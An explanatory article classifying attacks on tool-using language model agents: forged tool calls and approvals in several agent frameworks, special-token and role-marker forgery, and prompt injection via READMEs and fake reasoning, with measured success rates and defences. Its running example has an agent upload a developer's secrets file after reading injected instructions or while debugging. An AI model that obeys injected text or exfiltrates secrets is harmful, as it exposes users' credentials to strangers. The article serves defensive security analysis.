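# Classifying attacks on tool-using language model agents: forged calls, prompt injection and user-approved permissions

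## How a tool call gets from text to action

A language model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools for reading files, running commands, searching the web or sending mail. The model produces only text. When an agent deletes a directory or sends a file to a server, a program has read some text as a tool call (a structured request to run a named function with given arguments) and carried it out. A harmful call may run because someone other than the model made it, because an attacker's text led the model to make it, or because the user had already allowed calls of that kind. Each cause has a different remedy, though a call the user allowed may not need one.

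The software around the model is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them built for programming, and defines an agent as a model plus a harness, with the harness being everything except the model. Mini-SWE-agent, a research program of about 100 lines, sends a list of messages to the model, runs whatever commands come back, adds their output to the list and starts again. Its safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, surrounds a similar loop with policy rules, a second model that reviews proposed actions, and an operating-system sandbox that isolates commands from the rest of the machine. A tool call follows much the same route through both agents.

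### An upload in the log

Suppose a developer downloads a code repository and asks a coding agent to set it up. The agent installs packages and runs the tests. Along the way it uploads the project's secrets file, which holds her passwords and access keys, to a server that belongs to a stranger. The harness keeps a log, and the log has one line for the event:

`run_command | upload secrets file to outside server | completed`

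That line would be the same if the model had never requested the upload, if a stranger's text had led the model to request it, or if the developer had approved all such commands in advance. This is because each component along the route receives only some of the information about the call.

### From messages to numbers

Before each run of the model, the harness assembles a list of messages: the operator's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the developer's request and the results of earlier calls. Each message has a role. OpenAI's guide to "harmony", the format on which it trained its openly available gpt-oss models, lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (what a tool sent back). This order is also their ranking when instructions conflict, from system at the top to tool at the bottom. If the agent in the example opens the repository's README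 file, the text arrives as a tool message, which has the lowest rank.

A model works on numbers, so a component called the tokenizer converts the text into tokens. *LLMON* (2026), which proposes a markup language for model input, defines a token as an integer that can represent a segment of the input. The tokenizer treats some character sequences as single units, each with its own number, and never splits them or merges them with neighbouring text. Designers use these special tokens to mark structure. In harmony, token 200006 opens a message and token 200007 closes it, and the role's name comes directly after the opening token. Together they form a role marker, which is the only thing the model can use to identify where a piece of text came from.

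Yeung (2026), in *Inside the Prompt*, an explainer for the security firm HiddenLayer, describes the conversion as two passes. The software first turns the content of every message into ordinary tokens, and only then wraps each message in special ones. The order matters, because characters inside a message that happen to look like a marker then come out as plain text. In Yeung's example from GPT-4o, the marker for a system message becomes three numbers when the tokenizer recognises special tokens and thirteen when it doesn't. To a person reading the screen, the two versions are identical. (The number for the word "system" is also the same in both, one reason why imitation markers can work on a model at all.)

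### One stream for instructions and data

The model receives a single sequence of numbers in which the operator's rules, the developer's request and the stranger's README follow one another. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that all tokens in the input pass through the same attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions and has no built-in division between instructions to follow and data to work on.

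Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. Take the model's internal representation of a piece of text and ask how well anyone could tell from it whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally likely, even the best possible guesser errs with probability

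P = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text lie. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical and guessing is a coin toss, to 1, when they don't overlap anywhere. The error vanishes only at 1.

How much this proves depends on which representation one means. The vectors that the model first looks up for each token clearly overlap, because the word "the" gets the same vector in a system message and in a README. In deeper layers the model has already mixed in the context, including role markers, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without deriving it. The formula also doesn't give the size of the error, which could in principle be tiny in a well-trained model. That size has to be measured, and results so far suggest that it isn't negligible. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026)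 probed the internal states of models across four architectures and found that the role a model internally assigned to a text depended more on the text's style than on the tags around it.

Models therefore learn the ranking of roles through training. Developers fine-tune a model on conversations in which someone tries to override the system message and the correct reply declines, and the model then declines most such attempts. This lowers the risk, sometimes by a lot, but does not enforce the ranking. Pant and colleagues compare the problem to one in computers that keep program code and data in the same memory, where an attacker could write data that the machine then ran as code. Containing that problem took roughly three decades and several layers of defence, including a hardware bit that marks a region of memory as not executable. Their theorem allows for a similar remedy, since it does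 not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool may run.

### From numbers back to a call

The model generates text one token at a time. In the harmony format, a tool call is an assistant message whose header names the function and whose body holds the arguments, usually in JSON, a common notation for structured data. The message ends with token 200012, at which point the surrounding software should stop the model and act on the call. The call has no effect outside the text until the software does so. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, calls this "rather crude in-band signalling", meaning that commands travel in the same channel as everything else.

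A parser must now find the call in the output. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running models. According to its manual page *Tool Calling*, the model generates freely in automatic mode unless a tool opts in to strict checking. The parser extracts calls from this unconstrained text, so their arguments may be malformed. The parser for one family of models accepts calls as bare JSON lists, inside code blocks or between several kinds of tag. Strict checking rules out, during generation, any next token that would break the tool's declared format. According to the page, this guarantees "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

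A parser recognises a tool call by its format, which doesn't show whether the call is harmful or whether the model wrote it. A call that uploads a secrets file can be correctly formatted, and so can text that reaches the parser by some route other than the model's output.

Some harnesses also repair malformed calls. Ronacher found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 sometimes added invented fields to the file-edit calls of Pi, an open-source harness; in one user's session, this spoiled about 20% of those calls. Pi rejected them and asked the model to try again. Judging by its compressed code, Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, is far more tolerant: it accepts alternative argument names, repairs broken characters and silently drops unexpected fields. Pi also refuses every call in a message cut short by the length limit because, as Barbaste and colleagues explain, arguments recovered from such a message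 can pass validation and still be incomplete. The executed call may therefore differ from what the model wrote even without an attacker. Dropping a field hardly makes the call someone else's, but a repair that changed the destination of an upload might.

### The last checks

Next the harness looks up the tool's name, compares the arguments with the declared format and checks the permissions. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and human approval as steps that may come between a proposed call and its execution. In Codex, a rule matches the opening words of a command and returns allow, prompt or forbidden. Users can add hooks, which are their own commands that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop. According to *YUL* (2026), a hook that runs before a tool call can block it, and the model then receives the hook's message instead of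 a result and can try a corrected call.

Most of these checks are ordinary code, but some depend on a model's judgment. For example, when a command in Codex would need the user's approval, a separate model session can first assess the planned action against a written policy. The action is refused if the session times out or returns a garbled answer.

None of this identifies where a call came from, so a rule that allows uploads allows them regardless of who or what prompted them. If the call passes, the tool runs with whatever access the developer's account has. The harness then appends the output to the transcript as a tool message, and the model processes the whole transcript again. A README that the agent opened early on is still in the transcript several steps later, when the upload happens.

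### Three questions for one line

An investigator who has only the log line can put three questions to it.

A tool call is forged if the model didn't produce it. For example, a file in the repository might contain text formatted like a call, and a faulty harness might parse it as the model's. Investigators can check for this by looking for the call in the model's raw output from that moment.

*Whose instructions shaped it?* The model may have written the call because it followed a paragraph in the README addressed to coding agents. The call is then genuine, and the cause is prompt injection. This question is the hardest to answer because a complete record of the input shows which texts were present but not which of them influenced the model. One can rerun the task without the suspicious paragraph and see whether the upload disappears, but models choose their words partly at random, so a single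 run without the upload proves little.

*Who permitted the call, and did the harness enforce that permission as stated?* There may have been no attack. In that case, the installation failed, and the model uploaded the project's configuration, including secrets, to a public file-sharing site to debug the failure. The developer may have told the harness earlier to run every command without asking, or she may have told it to ask before any network access and it failed to do so. The log line is the same in both cases, and the only way to tell them apart is to compare her settings with the harness's documentation.

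The answers are independent. An injected call can be one the user approved in advance, and a forged call can pass a faulty permission check that should have stopped it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. Without the raw output, it may be impossible to tell who or what wrote the call.

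### Flaw, weakness or choice

Knowing the cause is not enough to tell whether there is a fault or, if there is, what kind. Older software has a clear example of each kind.

An implementation flaw is a component's failure to enforce a rule set by its documentation or design. For example, the programmers of a shop's website intend whatever a visitor types in the search box to be a search term, but they paste it into a command in SQL, the language of databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then read or alter the entire database. The well-known fix is to use parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database engine can never interpret that text as an instruction. David C notes that such attacks are now rare on websites.

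A policy choice exists where a person entitled to decide has knowingly allowed an action or accepted a risk. For example, an administrator reads what a backup program's automatic clean-up does and switches it on. A month later, the program deletes an old copy that a colleague wanted. The administrator may regret the setting, but the program has no bug. The label would not fit if the settings page had described the clean-up wrongly, because she would not have made the choice knowingly, or if an intern had switched it on, because the intern was not entitled to decide.

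A design weakness is harder to identify, because every part works as built and the design still cannot reliably enforce the boundary it needs. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic example, which he calls a nearly true story. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When a user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

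Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler can't refuse files in other directories, since users have good reasons to name those. A check for the billing file would miss the next sensitive file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone else added the licence. He argues that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the user's rights, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users could then direct output only to files for which they held such a reference.

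An agent that reads a README while it has access to the developer's passwords is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. David C argues that the agent is worse off, because designers can fix a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", with no separate place to record on whose behalf each sentence was written. He recommends limits outside the model, and cites the rule that a model processing some party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Forged calls also fit Hardy's pattern, but the deputy is the harness, which applies the developer's authority to text without checking who wrote it. The model may have done nothing at all. Because a harness is ordinary software, it can be repaired to keep track of which text came from the model.

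## Forged calls that the model never made

Until the summer of 2026, several widely used harnesses did not check whether a tool call had come from the model. At the Black Hat security conference that August, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, the founders of the company Stealth, presented a group of these flaws in software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel, under the name CoreBreak. According to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026), the attacks had different preconditions, but in each of them the software treated data shaped like a model's tool call as authoritative. In several attacks the model never ran, so the system prompt, the content filters and the model's learned refusals had no effect. trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a blog post that AI models drafted and a person reviewed, notes that there is no public evidence that anyone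 has used these flaws in a real attack.

A forged call can enter through the conversation history, through a direct connection to a tool, or through a parser that mistakes quoted text for a call.

### Calls planted in the history

Something has to store the transcript between runs of the model. A web application may store it in the user's browser, which sends it back with each new message. Anyone who controls the browser can then edit the transcript, and can add messages under the assistant's name as easily as under their own.

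According to the documentation of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, an agent treats its whole message history as trusted input. A message can hold text, a tool call or a tool result. In the Python version, if the most recent message contains a tool call, the agent runs that tool on its next invocation without calling the model first, so whoever wrote the call chooses the tool and its arguments.

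Running a tool call found at the end of the message history makes sense if only the harness can write to that history. The call is then either one the model has just made or one left pending when the agent stopped. But the event loop (the code that alternates between model and tools) infers who wrote a message from its type and position, so a client that controls both can forge a call. Better training wouldn't prevent this, because the loop runs the forged call without first calling the model.

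AWS's managed service Amazon Bedrock AgentCore had the same problem. Its harness builds on Strands, according to Ingber and Ivgi. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes the vulnerability (a CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). An authenticated user could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the event loop could run the named tool directly. The possible damage depended on which tools the customer had configured. AWS's server now rejects such requests before they reach the event loop.

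Requiring a login didn't prevent this attack, because AWS could tell from the account who had sent the request but not who had written the tool call inside it.

A filter that deletes one planted call from the history can expose another just above it, because the check in Strands inspects only the last message. The sample code in the documentation therefore keeps deleting until the last message contains no call.

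Pydantic AI, another Python framework, had a subtler mistake in its filter. According to *CVE-2026-65975 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the framework worked out the position of the last message before cleaning the messages. A client could end the history with a message that the cleaning would empty, such as a system message in an application where only the server may write those. The framework dropped the empty message, and the assistant message before it became the last one. If that message contained a planted call, the framework ran the call without inspecting it. Applications that checked tool calls in a hook around the model request were most at risk, since a call that skips the model also skips the hook.

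It is safer not to take the history from the client at all. Strands recommends that the application build the history itself and keep it in storage that nobody else can write to. AWS now does something close to this for tools that run on the caller's side. According to AWS's *Security and access controls*, the harness stores the model's call in the session, and the caller sends back only the result. A result that matches no stored call can't resume the tool. (Filtering out calls also leaves any planted tool results in place, and those can still mislead the model.)

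### Approvals that nobody gave

Some harnesses pause before a sensitive call and ask a person to confirm it. The person's answer arrives later as another message or event in the history, so an attacker who can write to the history can forge that answer.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, had this flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) lists three checks that ADK omitted when it received a confirmation: whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether the tool needed confirmation, and whether the arguments matched those of the original call. Someone able to insert events into the session could therefore run a tool that the model had never called, or approve a real call while changing its arguments. Google rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it in version 2.5.0.

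Vercel found a similar gap in its AI SDK, a toolkit for adding models to web applications. According to the release notes, *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202*, the SDK rebuilt approved calls from the messages the client sent and then ran them, so a client could invent an assistant message with a call already marked as approved. The corrected version checks the arguments against the tool's declared format and checks again whether the tool requires approval. If the developer has configured a secret key, it also verifies an HMAC, a short code that the server computes from a message and the key. Without the key, a client can't produce a valid code for an invented message.

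Only the HMAC checks who wrote the approval. A forged approval can have well-formed arguments and name a tool that requires consent. Judging by the release notes, an application that trusts client history and has no HMAC key would still seem to accept it.

An attacker can forge an approval without forging a call. If the model requested the upload of the secrets file and an attacker faked the developer's consent, the call is genuine and only the permission is forged. If the attacker also changed the destination while approving, the model never produced the call that ran, so the call is forged too.

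### Requests that go straight to the tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a separate program, called an MCP server, provides the tools. If the server does not require credentials, any program that can connect to it can use those tools without going through the harness.

The best-known case is a flaw in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's open-source program for testing MCP servers. Tenable, the security company that discovered the flaw, put the program's downloads at more than 38,000 a week. The developer uses a client, which sends requests through a proxy. Versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the two, according to the project's security advisory, republished by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL (2025). The proxy therefore accepted any request that reached it, including requests to launch commands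 on the machine. *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw under "Missing Authentication for Critical Function", with a severity of 9.4.

The Inspector case is a borderline example of a forged call, because the proxy accepted a stranger's request as the developer's, whereas an unprotected MCP server in ordinary use would accept it as the agent's. In both cases, the endpoint doesn't check who is connecting, and the remedy is to require authentication. Changing a model can't help, since the request never passes through one.

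An open endpoint sometimes gives attackers so much access that they don't need to forge a tool call. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026) describes a flaw in ADK that combined missing authentication with code injection. It let an outsider run arbitrary code on the server that hosted the agent, and so control the program that decides which tools to run.

Vercel's harness package for Codex shows why authenticating the connection may not be enough. Codex runs inside a sandbox, and a relay carries requests from the sandbox to tools that run on the host. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64650* (2026), the relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Whoever starts a process chooses its command line, so untrusted code in the sandbox could look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services without any request from the model.

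INCIBE lists the severity as medium, and the attack requires a narrow set of conditions, namely a Linux system, an active session and hostile code already in the sandbox. The last condition is not unusual for a coding agent, which routinely brings untrusted code into the sandbox when it installs packages or runs a stranger's tests.

According to trackr.live, the relay now runs a tool only if the request matches the name and input of a call it has observed the model make. Each authorisation works once and soon expires. This repair goes further than the other CoreBreak repairs because it ties every execution to a specific model output. AWS's fix blocks one kind of request but doesn't otherwise record where calls come from.

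### Quoted text that a parser runs

A forged call can also arise after the model has run, when the harness parses its output. Suppose the developer asks what the README says, and the model quotes a paragraph that contains an example of a tool call. If the harness searches the whole reply for anything resembling a call, it may run the example.

A model can quote the text of a tool call without requesting the call. If a parser executes the quoted text, the practical test for forgery is where the text appeared in the model's output. A call is genuine if the model wrote it in the part of the output that the format reserves for calls, even if an attacker persuaded the model to do so. If the text appeared in ordinary prose and the parser treated it as a call, the call is forged, because the parser produced it rather than the model.

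The source code of *harn-vm 0.7.9*, published on Docs.rs, shows why developers take this risk. The program runs agents written in a small language called Harn. Its parser accepts tool calls inside Markdown code blocks, although an earlier comment in the code describes tool names there as narration to be skipped. A later comment explains that models routinely wrap real calls in code blocks, and that skipping the contents "silently drops ~24% of real calls". Accepting them avoids that loss, but the parser then can't distinguish an example call from a real request.

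To address this, Harn has a second, stricter format that puts calls and prose in separate tags. According to the comments, if the model writes a call without the tags, the software reports an error and runs nothing until the model resends the call in the proper form. But a document can also contain tags made of ordinary characters. Special tokens separate the channels better, provided the parser looks for the token's ID and ignores text that spells it out.

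Ableidinger and Bowerman of Red Hat describe a related mistake, in which a model mixes its reasoning with a call and the parser takes the arguments from the reasoning. For example, a model might consider one destination for a file, reject it and choose another, but the tool would receive the rejected one. They present this as a general hazard and name no incident, and the comments in harn-vm don't mention an attack either. These accounts describe the mechanism well but don't show how often it causes harm.

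Training might help a little in this case, because a model could learn to paraphrase calls instead of quoting them. But it would then be worse at explaining documentation to programmers, and the parser would still run any call the model still quoted.

### Whose rule did the software break?

Most of these cases closely fit the definition of an implementation flaw. Only the model is supposed to originate the agent's tool calls. AWS now states this rule explicitly ("Tools run only as a result of model reasoning"), and Pydantic AI had a filter solely to enforce it. In both products, a component let through forged calls that it should have blocked.

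The failures are also deterministic. A forged call that gets past the check runs every time, so a programmer can write a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. No comparable test can show that a model will never follow instructions planted in the text it reads.

Strands is the difficult case because its documentation describes the history as trusted and makes developers responsible for keeping it that way. If software that works as documented is not at fault, the flaw is in the application that passes a client's messages to Strands unfiltered, much as a shop's website is at fault for pasting search terms into SQL.

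The shortcut is harmless in the many applications that never accept history from outside, and as The Hacker News points out, it does not make every Strands application remotely exploitable. Still, it seems broader than resuming requires. A narrower branch just above it in the code restores a call the agent itself stored before an interruption. In April 2026 a contributor warned that outsiders could inject calls and proposed removing the shortcut, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it.

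AWS's conduct suggests that a behaviour can still be treated as a vulnerability after the vendor has disclaimed responsibility for it. An unofficial mirror holds what appears to be an earlier version of AWS's *Security and access controls*, which stated that all input to the harness was trusted and that the harness did not filter content blocks. If that was the official text before the fix, AWS issued a CVE for behaviour that its documentation had made the customer's responsibility. On the current page, AWS promises the check for the managed harness but still leaves validation to customers who run agents on the plain AgentCore Runtime.

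The decision in such cases should depend on whether the developer was told about the risk and could do something about it. A Strands developer can keep the history on the server. If she has read the warning and forwards client messages anyway, the flaw is in her application. If the warning was missing or hard to find, she can't have accepted the risk knowingly, and a default that runs calls of unknown origin looks like a design weakness in the library. This question doesn't arise for the Inspector, because the missing authentication was between two parts of the same product.

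The current AWS page also makes the customer responsible for a risk that is hard to classify as call forgery. Unless the application strips the relevant fields, a caller can redirect the harness to a different model or provider. A caller who redirected it to their own server could presumably write the replies attributed to the model, including tool calls. Every call would then follow a model turn, as the rule requires, even though the operator's model produced none of them.

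### The upload in the log, if someone forged it

To investigate the uploaded secrets file, the investigator begins with the model's raw output from just before the upload. If the agent had reloaded a saved session from a shared folder and the upload happened before the model ran, the call was already in the saved session, and she needs to find out who could write to that folder. A model run after the upload doesn't show that the model made the call, because the model runs after every tool result. She also needs to check for missing records, because a model run that wasn't logged looks the same as one that never happened.

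If a package that the agent installed had sent the request through a faulty relay, the model's output from that time would exist but contain no matching call. If a stranger had connected directly to an MCP server, the call would probably appear only in the server's log, not in the harness's. If the parser had run a call that the model was only quoting, a search of the raw output would find the upload, so the investigator would have to check whether it appeared in the part of the output reserved for calls.

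When a call is planted, the instructions that shaped it came from whoever wrote it, and rerunning the model without the suspicious README would reveal nothing. When the model only quotes a call, the instructions came from the README's author, whose words the model copied without acting on them.

It is unclear whether the permission check failed. If the developer had allowed all uploads in advance, the check may have worked correctly and applied her consent to a stranger's request. If she had required approval for each upload, a planted call alone might only have produced an approval prompt on her screen. In Pydantic AI, tools that needed approval did not run automatically even when the filter failed. In ADK before version 2.5.0, the stranger could also have forged her answer to that prompt.

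## Text that misstates its source

If the investigator finds the upload in the part of the model's raw output reserved for calls, the model made the call, but it may have been wrong about who asked for it. The README might contain characters that look like the end of a tool message and the start of a new user message requesting the upload. A model that mistakes this text for a real user message still follows its ranking of roles, because it is doing what it believes the user asked.

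Text can be attributed to the wrong source when the tokenizer turns an attacker's characters into the control tokens that the harness uses to mark structure. This can also happen when the model treats ordinary tokens that imitate control tokens as real ones, or when the harness assigns a third party's text to the wrong role before the model runs.

### Typed characters that become control tokens

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned that tokenizers often look for special tokens in any text they receive, and he compared the danger to SQL injection. Willison (2024) relayed the warning in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* and pointed to the `split_special_tokens` option in Hugging Face's transformers, a widely used library for running models. The option encodes special-token strings as ordinary text. Willison expected the library's function for assembling chat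 prompts to handle the problem too, but wanted confirmation.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, state exactly what a safe tokenizer has to achieve. Let C be the set of control tokens that a model's chat template (its rules for laying out a conversation) uses, and let E(t) be the tokens that the encoder produces from a text t. The channel is unforgeable if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker can write.

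Attacker text must never produce a control token. A standard tokenizer breaks this condition when the text contains a marker's exact spelling, because it encodes the template and the messages with the same function, even though only the template should be able to produce control tokens.

To measure how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and kept the 256 that had a chat template, at least one control token, and a tokenizer that loaded without running the publisher's own code. In all 256, some text in a user message produced a control token. Control tokens could also be forged through the chat function that Willison had hoped for in 99.6% of the tokenizers, and in 56.6% with the recommended option switched on.

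The option falls short because it covers only tokens that the model's publisher has declared special, and for 56.2% of the models the publisher declared at least one control token as an ordinary addition to the vocabulary. The tokens it misses most often are the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning, which agents depend on. With the option on, control tokens could still be forged in 84.7% of the 59 Qwen tokenizers, but in none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

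Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found the same gap in a separate count. The option misses tool markers in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which together serve 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models. They also confirmed that vLLM 0.11.0 turns a marker typed inside a tool result into the real control token. All this applies to organisations that run open models themselves. Some hosted services reject such strings, and outsiders can't inspect how the others encode them.

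Escaping text for the web doesn't necessarily help either. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines Handlebars, a web template engine that some developers also use to build prompts. Its double-brace form escapes characters that have a meaning in HTML but leaves square brackets alone. It therefore doesn't protect a prompt whose chat format marks roles with square brackets, though a developer may assume it does.

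Zhan and colleagues point out that the two encodings look identical as text, so an investigator can't detect this kind of forgery from a text log. The investigator needs the token numbers, or the exact tokenizer and settings to recompute them.

### Markers without names

Yang and colleagues propose to fix the tokenizer so that no string in a message can be encoded as a control token. They empty the table in which the tokenizer first looks up marker strings, but each control token keeps its number and its learned vector. When the software builds a prompt, it first fills the chat template with placeholders instead of messages, so every marker in the result must come from the template. It converts those markers directly into their numbers, then encodes everything else, including the messages, with the modified tokenizer.

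Many developers instead filter marker strings out of messages, which damages text that contains them legitimately, such as the text an agent handles when it works on chat software. Yang and colleagues asked five models to copy, identify, count or redact the markers in a block of text. Average accuracy was 59.9% with nameless tokenization, 8.5% with the standard tokenizer and 2.2% after a filter had stripped the markers. On ordinary prompts without an attack, nameless tokenization produced exactly the same tokens as the standard tokenizer.

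Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder and noted that emptying the table isn't enough for Kimi-K2, an open model whose base vocabulary includes five tool markers. For such models, their encoder also never splits text in a way that produces the markers' token numbers. Neither method protects a system that lets callers supply token numbers directly.

### How much the token itself matters

Closing this channel stops attacks only to the extent that they depend on the token rather than on the characters. Earlier work had not separated the two. In *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026), wrapping injected instructions in forged role markers raised the average attack success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, which runs complete tasks with tools, and from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent, which checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned result. But the forged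 messages differed from the plain ones in both their characters and their tokens.

Zhan and colleagues held the characters fixed. Each model received the same attack twice, once with the markers as control tokens and once with the markers split into ordinary tokens. Splitting makes the input 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might itself change the model's behaviour. They therefore added a control version that kept the markers intact and split ordinary words into the same number of extra pieces. The value of the token is then

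Δ = success rate with intact markers − success rate with split markers,

for inputs of equal length. On three of four model families, Δ was between 39 and 66 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B it was 8 points for harmful actions and close to zero for data theft.

Yang and colleagues got a much smaller figure. In their main test, averaged over five models, a forged user message succeeded 99.9% of the time with real control tokens and 92.8% of the time with a marker that lacked them. The same instruction with no marker succeeded 62.4% of the time. The marker's appearance therefore raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points, and the real tokens added another 7.

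| Test | Model | Success with control tokens (%) | Success with same text in ordinary tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a set string, plain task instruction (Yang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Same, with a warning in the system message | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Harmful tool call (Zhan and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 39.7 |
| Harmful tool call (Zhan and colleagues) | GLM-4.5 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
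| Harmful tool call (Zhan and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 84.8 | 75.3 |

The three rows for Llama-3.1-8B account for most of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues placed the attacker's text, which asked for a harmless string, in the user's message. The model complied 63.2% of the time without any marker, and anything shaped like a message boundary raised the rate to almost 100%, so the token could barely increase it further. When they added a warning to the system message that the user's message was data, not instructions, the unmarked attack's success rate fell to 4.1%, but the forged message with real tokens still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Removing the tokens roughly halved the forged message's success rate. In Zhan and colleagues' test, the text arrived in a tool result and asked for something harmful, so the model had reason to resist from the start.

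Control tokens seem to matter most when something else would otherwise have stopped the attack. They had little room to change the outcome in either GPT-OSS-20B or Gemma-4-31B. Despite the warning, GPT-OSS-20B followed the forged message at least 98% of the time, with or without control tokens. The warning worked so well on Gemma-4-31B that the attack succeeded only 8.1% of the time even with real tokens.

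Qwen3-8B differs for another reason. It writes out its reasoning before acting, and apparently infers from the characters that a new message has begun. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the gap grew from 8 to 50 points. An earlier experiment by Deng and colleagues found no gap on this model, but it measured the probability of the attacker's call in cases where that probability was already above 99%, so it could barely register a change.

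The success of forged tool results depends more on control tokens. In these attacks, the attacker's text imitates the output of a tool that never ran, such as a clean security scan. On Qwen-3.8-27B, with the warning in place, such forgeries succeeded 53.4% of the time with real tokens and 0.7% without. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model accepts text as a tool result only if control tokens mark it as one. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from one model, because the forgery rarely succeeded in either form on Ministral-3-8B, the only other model they could test. Zhan and colleagues built forgeries from tool markers alone, which the usual option leaves intact, and found gaps of 9 to 20 points on every model that had such markers.

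Removing the token can also make attacks more successful. For forged system messages under the plain task instruction, nameless tokenization raised the average success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%. Without the token, the imitation marker and the instruction are both inside the user's message, where some models are more likely to comply.

Ordinary tokens can carry the same authority as a control token. Zhan and colleagues traced that authority to the vector that the model looks up for the control token. After pretraining, developers train the model on conversations in which this vector appears only where a new message begins, so the model can learn to treat it as a sign that new instructions follow. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack worked just as well when they substituted the vector of the nearest ordinary token, which an attacker can type. They also searched more than a hundred alternative spellings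 of the control tokens per model. The best spelling for each model came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack, and on three of the four models it used such neighbouring tokens.

### Imitations that the tokenizer handles correctly

With a sound tokenizer, an imitation marker reaches the model as ordinary text inside a correctly labelled tool message. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested whether this protects commercial models. They injected text that imitated a whole exchange in which the user asks for a second task. As a baseline, they had the real user ask for the same task.

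On one part of AgentDojo, injected requests succeeded 63% to 104% as often as genuine ones, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5, for instance, carried out 28.6% of the tasks when the request came from the user and 29.7% when it came from a tool result. The difference is within the margin of error, so the model treated the two kinds of request about alike.

Edelman and colleagues note that Zhan and colleagues found the attack weaker without real control tokens, and reply that current models are still vulnerable "when implemented correctly". The findings are compatible. Edelman and colleagues compare the attack's success rate with the user's own, which shows whether the model treated the injected text as the user's, whereas Zhan and colleagues report only how often the attack succeeded. By that second measure, Edelman and colleagues' injections on commercial models succeeded in 22% to 62%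 of cases, well within the range that Zhan and colleagues found for split markers. Edelman and colleagues show that an imitation token can pass for the user, but they did not test real control tokens, so their results leave open whether those would work even better.

The attacker had more freedom than usual because the harness did not escape any characters in the tool result. With AgentDojo's standard output format, which does escape characters, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. In another common format, which escapes quotation marks and line breaks, it worked on both models at about 83% of the baseline, so the choice of format helps, but not reliably.

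*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* uses the term "role confusion" for the underlying failure, in which a model treats text as coming from a role that the text only imitates. To measure it, the researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each role's tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the tag from the model's internal state. Only the tags varied, so the probe could not learn to identify roles by style. They then applied the probe to text whose style did not match its tag. Passages written like a model's private reasoning but tagged as a user message scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

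This misreading affects what agents do. In one experiment, an agent with access to a secrets file had to summarise a web page containing an instruction to upload the file. Five of six models almost never obeyed the instruction alone, but all six uploaded the file in 56% to 70% of attempts when the page also contained fake reasoning in the model's own style. Across 1,000 attempts with ordinary injections, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This is only a correlation, but another test gives better evidence of cause. When the researchers rewrote fake reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

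Style is only part of the explanation. Edelman and colleagues asked models to identify who had sent a snippet, and varied misleading content and fake markers separately. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but failed on fake markers, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on content. An imitation that combines misleading content with fake markers therefore works on both models.

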